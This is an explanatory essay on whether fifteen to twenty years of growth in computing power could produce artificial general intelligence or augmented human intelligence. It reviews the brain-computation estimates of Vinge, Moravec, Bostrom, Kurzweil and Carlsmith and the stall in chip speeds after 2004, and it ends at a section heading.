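# Whether Fifteen to Twenty Years of Accelerating Progress Could Produce Artificial General Intelligence or Augmented Human Intelligence

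## The claim and the terms it uses

Computers have grown exponentially more powerful for most of a century. Since the 1990s, some forecasters have argued that another fifteen to twenty years of this growth might be enough to make people markedly smarter or to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Early versions of the argument came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* compared the growth of computing power with estimates of the brain's processing power. Later writers made the same basic argument with different numbers.

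The claim has three premises:

1. Some measurable quantity, such as computing power, will keep growing at something like its recent pace for fifteen to twenty years.
2. Some level of that quantity is enough for general intelligence in a machine, or for a marked rise in human intelligence.
3. Growth will reach that level before it stops.

If all of this is true, AGI or augmented intelligence becomes possible within fifteen to twenty years. Whether anyone then builds it depends on money, motive and law, which most forecasters take for granted. Bostrom, however, argued that every step toward smarter machines brings commercial or military benefits, and that there is no natural stopping point before human level.

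The premises can fail separately. Computing power could double for decades and still fall far short of the required level. The required level could be modest, but progress in chip-making could stall just before reaching it. No amount of computing might be enough if machines lack something else.

### Finite growth, and no runaway

A common and correct reply is that no exponential lasts, and the forecasters mostly agreed. Bostrom thought the trend in computing would lose its predictive power after about fifteen years, well before engineers reached the ultimate limits of physics. In *The future of growth*, Vinding quotes one calculation in which computers would need some 250 years of uninterrupted doubling to reach the physical maximum for a one-kilogram machine. He also cites the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who put the outer bound at 600 years for a civilisation spreading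 through space at the speed of light. Both figures are far longer than the twenty years in the claim.

Nearer limits could undermine the forecast. Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) noted that if the trend at the time continued, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years, and that industry plans covered only two or three more generations of chips, perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. This is a much better objection than "no exponential lasts" because it gives a limit that can be compared with what the forecast requires. A hundredfold gain is fewer than seven doublings, so if general intelligence needed a thousand times the computing power then available, those plans would not have provided enough.

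The claim also does without a runaway. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smarter than any person designs a still smarter one, and so on. Yudkowsky (2007) separated that idea from "accelerating change", the view that technology follows smooth curves from which one can read off when AI will arrive. The two even conflict when pushed hard: extending today's curve for computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI makes little sense if such AI would bend the curve. The fifteen-to-twenty-year claim avoids that conflict because it extends the curve only as far as the threshold. Whatever feedback comes afterwards is a separate forecast. (Feedback that starts earlier, with AI speeding up research before it reaches human level, would shorten the wait.)

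So an argument against the explosion can leave the claim standing. In a series of posts for Princeton CITP that began with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten, a sceptic, wrote that a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, yet its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". But the balance still doubles in about seventy years, so an owner who needs only twice the opening balance will get it without an explosion.

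### How general is general?

People who predict AGI do not all mean the same thing by it. According to *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of AGI, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists in 2001. An older definition required systems to rival the human brain in both complexity and ability. *Position* drops the comparison with the brain because today's leading AI systems succeed without learning as humans do. The brain's processing power may still be a useful guess at how much computing general intelligence takes, but it is not part of the definition of AGI.

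Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now defines AGI on a scale. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. A forecaster who switches definitions can therefore move a predicted date by several years without changing any belief about the technology.

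Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, puts AGI near the top of that scale. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" in which a system that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, which almost no human could do. *A Definition of AGI* uses an intermediate standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and bases its measurements on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to divide cognition into distinct abilities.

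The standard for AGI can also change, or be missing altogether. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus objected when Legg described AGI as beating typical human performance on nearly all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus considered this a lower standard than the one the two had discussed in public a year before. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even a fixed test leaves room for argument, because the score can depend on the software that connects the model to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and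 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

Human intelligence augmentation means raising what human minds can do, through genes, drugs, implants or tools. Vinge called it "intelligence amplification". It has no agreed threshold either, and "markedly smarter" could describe a higher average, a higher ceiling, or an ordinary person who does extraordinary work only with a machine's help. Some writers treat augmentation as an aid to AI as well as an alternative to it. McCabe (2008), in *Singularity Objections*, suggested that brain research might reveal the neural basis of working memory, which IQ tests seem partly to measure, and so let researchers raise their own intelligence. Yudkowsky imagined people with brain–computer interfaces, which exchange signals between brain and computer, designing the next generation of interfaces.

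Both are possible in principle, but the growth premise needs a separate argument here. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double anyone's working memory, and progress in genetics or surgery has its own pace, which depends partly on how long trials take and how long children take to grow up.

### What Moore's law measures

Most early forecasters extrapolated the growth of computing power, usually calling it Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published a graph of the number of components on an integrated circuit, a small piece of silicon printed with an entire electronic circuit. Brooks's *The End of Moore's Law* notes that the graph had only four real data points, for circuits with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components from 1962 to 1965. Moore projected that the number would double every year for another ten years, and the projection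 held. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years from then on.

The gain came from shrinking components. To fit twice as many into the same area, a manufacturer reduces each one to about 71% of its former width. After 25 doublings, the equipment has to be about 5,800 times more precise, and the same area holds more than 33 million times as many components. Shrinking worked for so long because a digital component only has to distinguish yes from no, and a smaller component can do this as well as a larger one until there are too few atoms left to make it.

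Moore plotted component density, but people soon applied the name "Moore's law" to chip speed, the rate at which a processor carries out operations, and to computing per dollar. For decades the three rose together, since smaller transistors also switch faster, and few forecasters had reason to distinguish them. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) reckoned that each doubling of density also doubled speed, for a fourfold gain in computing power. But the three need not rise together. Designers can add transistors to a chip without making it faster, and a buyer can get more computing for the same money from many cheap processors working in parallel.

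Computing per dollar is the relevant measure for the claim, as both Kurzweil and Bostrom said. In a postscript of 2000, Bostrom proposed asking how much computing $100 million would buy, whatever the speed of any single processor. That measure still leaves out the size of the budget. A laboratory that spends ten times as much on the same chips gets ten times the computing, which is one reason computing for AI has lately grown faster than Moore's law.

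### Two meanings of "accelerating"

A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially, and its doubling time stays constant. At 60% a year, it doubles about every eighteen months. People loosely call such growth accelerating because each year's absolute gain is larger than the last.

Kurzweil made the stronger claim that the doubling time itself shrinks. He calculated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In his explanation, better computers help engineers design better ones, which by itself produces steady exponential growth. Spending on computing also rises exponentially, which pushes up the growth rate.

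Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, doubted that there are more than a handful of examples of such growth in nature or society. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on the post that human population had grown this way over the long run, with its annual growth rate rising from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He added that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely.

For a window of twenty years the dispute matters less than one might expect. Kurzweil fitted the twentieth-century data with this curve:

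calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve's doubling time is about 1.2 years in 2000 and a little over eleven months in 2020, and the curve rises about 450,000-fold between those dates. Steady growth at the 2000 rate would have produced a rise of about 100,000-fold, a level the accelerating curve reaches only two years sooner. Plain exponential growth therefore accounts for about 17 of the 19 doublings over those twenty years, although acceleration would make an enormous difference over a century.

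### From a growth rate to a date

With a steady doubling time, the arithmetic fits on one line:

**years to threshold = doubling time × log₂(required ÷ available)**

"Required" is the level that suffices for general intelligence, "available" is the level today, and log₂ counts the doublings between them. If a machine needs a thousand times more computing than is now available, that is ten doublings, or fifteen years at eighteen months each. Run the other way, the formula shows how much growth a window buys:

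| Doubling time | Growth in 15 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 33,000 times (15 doublings) | about 1,000,000 times (20 doublings) |
| 18 months | about 1,000 times (10 doublings) | about 10,000 times (13.3 doublings) |
| 24 months | about 180 times (7.5 doublings) | about 1,000 times (10 doublings) |

People have used "Moore's law" for both yearly doubling and doubling every two years. Over fifteen years, yearly doubling produces about 180 times as much as doubling every two years.

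Misjudging the required level changes the forecast date surprisingly little. If the true requirement is ten times the estimate, growth needs another 3.3 doublings to reach it. That takes 3.3 years at a doubling time of twelve months, five years at eighteen months, and 6.6 years at twenty-four months. Bostrom wrote that a tenfold increase in his own estimate for the brain would add "three to five years". Kurzweil likewise thought that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years.

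This comfort is limited, because Bostrom's low and high estimates for the brain were a thousandfold apart. That gap is ten doublings, which would take the entire twenty-year window at two years each. Underestimating the doubling time is worse, because it lengthens the whole wait proportionally. Someone who expects to reach a threshold in ten years with yearly doubling will wait twenty years if each doubling takes two.

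The formula offers no such protection against a mistake about the link between computing and intelligence. If the missing ingredient is a learning method that nobody has found, there is no number to enter as "required", and a smooth curve for computing gives no date. The physicist Michio Kaku raised this objection, arguing that a computer that matched the brain's speed would still lack the software to make everything work. Cannon (2011) quotes him in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks* and replies that algorithms were improving too, faster than the hardware. Kurzweil had already granted that sufficient hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and expected researchers to get the software by copying the design of the brain.

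Narrower tasks provide some evidence about the link. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity cites work by Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Each doubling brought roughly the same gain as the one before. Thorstad uses the result to argue against runaway growth, and it is a stronger objection to that than to the finite claim. Ten or twenty doublings would still bring ten or twenty steps of progress, and if AGI lies within that many steps, the forecast can come true on schedule. But data on chess or the weather cannot show how many steps general intelligence takes, or whether more computing leads there at all. In the 1990s, the human brain was the only working example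 of general intelligence from which forecasters could estimate the requirement.

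## 1993 to 2005: setting computer growth against the power of the brain

Comparisons between computers and brains are older than the forecasts that relied on them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it "more probable than not" that a machine far beyond any human intellect would be built in the twentieth century. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, and guessed that a hundred billion dollars might buy enough artificial neurons, at ten dollars each, to simulate a whole brain. Large computers would soon pulse about a million times faster than neurons, but the brain works far more in parallel, so Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be massively parallel too. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A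 machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more again. Good had no rate of growth with which to calculate a date from his cost estimate and his picture of the brain, and he presented his guess about the century as a personal opinion.

### Vinge's window

Nearly thirty years later, Vinge had a growth curve to work from. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four ways in which people might create an intelligence greater than their own:

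1. An AI becomes superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
3. People and computers work together so closely that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved very steadily for decades. Mostly on that basis, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

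Vinge did not calculate these dates from a measured threshold, because nobody agreed on one. He described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Participants generally accepted that a mind could exist in something other than a brain, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than those computers. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap takes fifteen years to close and a gap of ten billion takes about fifty. The smaller gap would close within Vinge's window, but the larger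 one would last until the 2040s.

He took the pessimists seriously and described what failure would look like. If neurons were that powerful, or if critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right about the limits of machines, hardware growth would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain the trend. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none of them would ever wake up. Few forecasters offer a sign that readers can check, though this one proved hard to interpret. Chip speeds did stall from about 2004, but heat was the cause, and computing per dollar kept improving.

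Vinge expected that, even if all went well, the software would take many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier route than AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. He counted the use of ordinary tools as amplification, writing that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

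Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the essay, suggested letting human–computer teams enter chess tournaments, designing software that made groups more effective than their members, and treating the internet as a joint human–machine tool. A direct link to the brain that carried only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely, and adding a new pathway to an adult brain would be harder still. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection.

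His argument compares starting points, and it is weaker on speed. A programmer can change a program and test it again the same day, whereas a surgeon who changes a brain may need years to learn the result. The steady curve that justified Vinge's dates applied to the computer in each human–computer pair, and he had no similar curve for the human. (The software tools on his list have since come along much faster than the implants.)

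### Moravec's retina

To turn the hardware trend into a date, someone had to estimate the brain's processing power. The best-known attempt is by Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, who started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs already did something similar. The estimate has four steps:

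1. **Measure the retina's output.** About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections per second.
2. **Find the cost of one detection.** A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement.
3. **Multiply.** Ten million detections at 100 instructions each come to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
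4. **Scale up.** The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it should be worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce a thousand precisely timed pulses per second. He assumed instead that efficient programs could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. This assumption is reasonable for the retina, where engineers knew what the tissue was for, but nobody could have written such a program for most of the brain.

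Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The first was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, and if Kasparov had used only a three-hundredth, the match would have fitted an estimate ten times higher equally well. The second check compared the brain's memory with its speed. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is roughly the ratio in ordinary computers.

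In Hanson and others' *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain, because it is a flat, highly optimised structure while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would lower Moravec's figure to between 10^12 and 10^13. Yet Sandberg's own rough count, based on signals between small columns of cortical cells, came to 10^16. Moravec defended scaling by volume because evolution can use the same tissue for one large neuron or two small ones. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than average brain tissue, so he did not know whether his estimate was too high or too low.

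### Did computing power set the pace?

To link hardware to ability, Moravec also proposed that AI improves as fast as its researchers get access to faster machines. His best evidence came from computer vision. A machine with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could follow complicated grey patches, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road.

In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. He wrote that AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for decades because their budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Once even cheap machines passed 1 MIPS, programs began to read text and recognise speech.

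Hanson, an economist, objected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought progress there depended on processor speed. They worked instead on problems where a program's knowledge seemed to be the limit, and there was no reason to expect progress on those problems to keep pace with hardware. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and knowledge. When pressed on whether the knowledge would arrive as fast as the computing power, he said other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but computing power was the "pacing factor" for AI under current circumstances.

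Hanson also asked whether, if computers set the pace, it would make sense to fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation and that the price of computing halves every year. They reach 100 million MIPS each, and full AI, in year 20. If the same budget supports 125 researchers with eight times the computing power each, the hardware is ready in year 17. With ten researchers and a $10 million supercomputer each, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck.

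That answer is sensible, but it weakens the original claim, because if AI also takes some number of experiments, the date when the hardware is ready is only the earliest possible date for AI. Hanson pointed out that the model needed to include the number of trials required, the cost of each, and how the number of trials grew with the workforce. If adding people never made research less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research immediately, then hire millions of researchers on the day computers became cheap enough.

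Moravec based his forecast on when computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his brain estimate, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were already available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS, so they needed to become a million times more powerful, which takes twenty doublings. They would reach that level in about 2017 if their power doubled every year, or about 2027 if it doubled every eighteen months.

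### Bostrom's two thresholds

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and calculated an upper one by counting signals in the brain:

**10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17**

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, treating each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a computer might replace each group with something simpler.

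The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom considered two doubling times, which gave him four dates:

| Brain estimate | Growth needed from 1997 | Date at 12 months per doubling | Date at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14, from the retina | about 67 times (6 doublings) | 2004 | 2008 |
| 2.5 × 10^17, from counting signals | about 170,000 times (17 doublings) | 2015 | 2024 |

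These are dates for the world's best supercomputer, and Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had machines as powerful.

He trusted the trend for fifteen years, to 2012. Only the lower estimate falls within that period, since computers would reach the upper estimate in 2015 at the earliest. After 2012, he wrote, a forecaster would have to ask what was physically feasible, but feasibility alone does not determine when anyone will build it. He still thought hardware equal to the brain would probably exist by 2025. The computer industry had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and several replacements for existing chips were under development.

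Bostrom also gave a date for the software, though a much less certain one. He proposed to copy the brain's basic principles of learning, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would discover enough of them within fifteen years, which again meant 2012. Part of his case was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier.

His better argument was that there might not be much to discover. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can help process what their fingers feel when they read Braille. If one piece of cortex can learn another's job, evolution probably did not design each piece separately, and a handful of general learning rules might account for most of what an adult brain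 can do.

Bostrom was less successful at picking the learning rules. He thought that backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, worked well up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he preferred methods closer to biology. Engineers later used backpropagation to train vastly larger networks, and general learning from large amounts of data turned out to be very powerful. They did not first have to work out how the brain learns.

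Bostrom kept adding postscripts as the dates approached. In 2000 he thought hardware was slightly ahead of schedule, because IBM planned a computer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10^15 operations per second by about 2005. In October 2005 the fastest computer was Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. That was about a quarter of what IBM had planned, but well above Moravec's estimate for the brain. Between the two records, the speed of the fastest computer had doubled about every twelve and a half months, close to the faster of the two rates Bostrom had assumed.

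He also reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he clarified that he had meant to outline a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that a case against it was also possible. Overall, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Kurzweil's longer curve

Bostrom's fifteen-year limit applied to inferences from the progress of chips. Kurzweil tried to get past it by treating chips as one stage in a longer history. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, which used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one technology ran out of room for improvement, another took over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and growth to continue by some other means. Moravec's chart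 of 150 machines bends upwards much as Kurzweil's does.

The long record is good evidence that the trend can continue after one technology reaches its limits. It is weaker evidence that a successor will always be ready in time, since it includes only four changes of technology. It also does not show which technology will come next, though Kurzweil suggested chips with thousands of layers, carbon nanotube circuits, and computing with light or molecules.

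In remarks reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that follows his predictions, Kurzweil says he used this kind of data in 1999 to forecast human-level intelligence in computers by 2029. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020, which he took to be the processing power of a human brain, and that programmers would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses a lower figure of 10^16 and a fitted curve to estimate that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2023.

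Kurzweil allowed the years between the hardware date and 2029 for developing the software. He proposed to do this by scanning brains in fine detail, at first by slicing up a frozen brain and later by sending microscopic robots through the blood vessels of a living one. He expected scanning to improve exponentially because it relies on computing. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing the collection of biological data with insight into biology. Linden thought that data may well grow exponentially but that understanding grows much more slowly. This is a serious problem for the 2029 date, because Kurzweil's curves describe the scanners and computers but not the time it takes to work out what a scan means. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil acknowledged that many observers accepted his twenty-year forecast for the hardware but that the software was "more controversial".

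Kurzweil saw human augmentation as part of the same development. He predicted that neural implants would improve memory and thinking in the 2020s, and that people would gradually merge with their machines. As evidence he cited cochlear implants, implants that suppress the tremors of Parkinson's disease, and a chip that let a paralysed stroke patient move a cursor. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none showed that an implant could make a healthy person more intelligent. Kurzweil also gave no figure for how good an implant would have to be.

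### Later estimates of the brain's computing power

The most thorough review of the brain estimates came after most of these hardware dates had passed. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can. He compared this to studying an existing bridge to learn how many bricks a bridge needs. The number found may be enough, but a cleverer builder might need far fewer.

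Carlsmith gave most weight to a method like Bostrom's. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought neurons most plausibly fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, a model of the brain would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He expected that range to cover learning too, but with less confidence.

Most of the difference from Bostrom comes from the firing rate, which he assumed to be 100 signals a second. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's formula gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, much closer to Moravec's figure than to Bostrom's upper estimate.

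Carlsmith considered the retina a less reliable basis for estimates than Moravec did. Moravec had assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling up to the whole brain multiplies this by anywhere from a thousand to a million, depending on whether the two are compared by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Carlsmith treated the resulting estimates as weak evidence, partly because those networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

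He also looked for an upper limit in physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer that erased bits as ordinary computers do could perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on that much power. Several experts were confident that matching the brain would take far less, though the figure is not a strict limit because the brain may not work that way.

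| Source | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Vision programs, scaled from the retina | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of cortical cells | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Bits crossing every synapse | 10^17 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | Kurzweil's figure for the whole brain | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 2005 postscript | Simulating neurons in fine biological detail | 2 × 10^19 |
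| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signalling between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Image-recognition networks, scaled from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |

The table mixes computer instructions, bits and floating-point operations, but the difference in units hardly matters when the figures span seven powers of ten. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. With 10^15, Bostrom's method would have given a date between 2007 and 2012, within the fifteen years for which he trusted the trend.

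### Hardware first, software later

The early forecasts for supercomputers did well. Blue Gene/L had passed the lower estimate by 2005. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above Bostrom's upper estimate and within his range of dates. Kurzweil's forecast for cheap machines did worse. Carlsmith put the price of a V100, a chip widely used for AI, at about $10,000 for up to 10^14 FLOP/s. At that price, $1,000 bought up to 10^13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Kurzweil thought a brain required, although consumer chips offered more computing power per dollar.

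General AI did not arrive with either supercomputer record, so the date of hardware parity cannot be treated as the date of AGI. This is consistent with Bostrom and Kurzweil, who both said that hardware was only part of what was needed. It is not a fair test of Moravec's claim about pace, which concerned the machines AI researchers use; he had predicted that supercomputers would be busy with physics. The result best fits Vinge's version, in which the software arrives only after computers have gone well past the brain.

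To illustrate why speed is not enough, Vinge also asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Extra computing makes the wrong program produce the same failures sooner, so it helps only if the program already works in roughly the right way.

Late software may also make AI's arrival more abrupt, even if the wait looks like evidence against AI. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* argues that if processing power is the constraint, AI will improve gradually as computers do. If the constraint is a missing idea, that idea could be discovered when computers able to run a human-level mind are already cheap and plentiful, and the change could be very sudden.

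The brain estimates also leave out the computing needed for training. They cover only running a mind that already exists, but developers of modern AI have to train one first. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that recognises images. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much.

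Moravec had partly foreseen this. He imagined factories where computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own would do the training and copy the results into every robot. That would have been plenty for ResNet-152. A computer just fast enough to classify ten pictures a second would need about three years to perform 10^19 operations, and one a thousand times faster would need little more than a day. Nobody in the 1990s had a comparable figure for training a general intelligence.

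## 2004 to 2011: chip speeds stall and the argument is restated

Until about 2004, each generation of chips had smaller transistors that also ran faster. The engineer Robert Dennard had explained in 1974 why this need not make chips hotter. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 1/k of its former size and lowers the voltage by the same factor. The same area then holds k² times as many transistors, and each can switch k times as often. The energy of one switch depends on the transistor's capacitance and on the square of its voltage, so it falls to 1/k³. Multiplying the three gives the change in heat per unit area:

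**k² × k × 1/k³ = 1**

The heat stays constant. In a typical generation k is about 1.4, so a chip could have twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast on the same power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

In 2005 Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* why scaling had broken down. Chip makers had cut the supply voltage from 5 volts in the mid-1990s to little more than 1 volt and could not go much lower. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, and it needs a supply well above that threshold to switch quickly. Engineers could lower the threshold too, but then the transistor never turns fully off, and the current leaking through it grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold by about 160 millivolts increases the leakage roughly a hundredfold. The leakage comes from the thermal motion of electrons, which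 does not depend on the transistor's size. Course notes from the University of Cambridge put the practical minimum supply voltage at about 1 volt.

Once voltage stopped falling, adding more and faster transistors meant more heat. Designers had little room for more heat, because they had been doubling clock speeds with each generation instead of multiplying them by 1.4, and power density had already risen thirtyfold.

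Chipmakers therefore began to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A processor uses less energy per operation when it runs slowly, so two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed on less power, but someone has to divide the work between them. As Brooks points out, multicore chips kept total operations per second growing, but simple programs did not speed up at the same rate, and cores sit idle when there are too few separate tasks.

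### What the stall changed

After 2004, Kurzweil could no longer count on each doubling of transistor density to double chip speed as well. But computing per dollar kept growing. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) calculated from several decades of prices that it rose tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled every twenty months. The top supercomputers doubled in speed every thirteen or fourteen months between 1993 and 2008, partly because builders kept adding processors.

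Forecasts that compared computers with brains could hold up better than most after this change, since neurons also work slowly and in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 model of 22 million neurons whose speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, with 23% lost to overhead at 8,192. Artificial neural networks also divide well among processors, and graphics chips, designed to do many multiplications at once, turned out to suit them. Brooks calls it "a bit of a sleight of hand" to plot such chips on the same curve as older processors. That is a fair objection about Moore's law, but a forecaster who needs total computing per dollar can count graphics chips if the software can use them.

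The stall was a bigger problem for forecasts in which a mind simply runs faster on each new chip. In one scenario, AIs take two years of their own time to double the speed of their hardware. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over in four years. More cores can run more such minds, or a larger one, but they can make the same mind think faster only until the processors spend too much time exchanging signals.

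### Sotala and McCabe answer the critics

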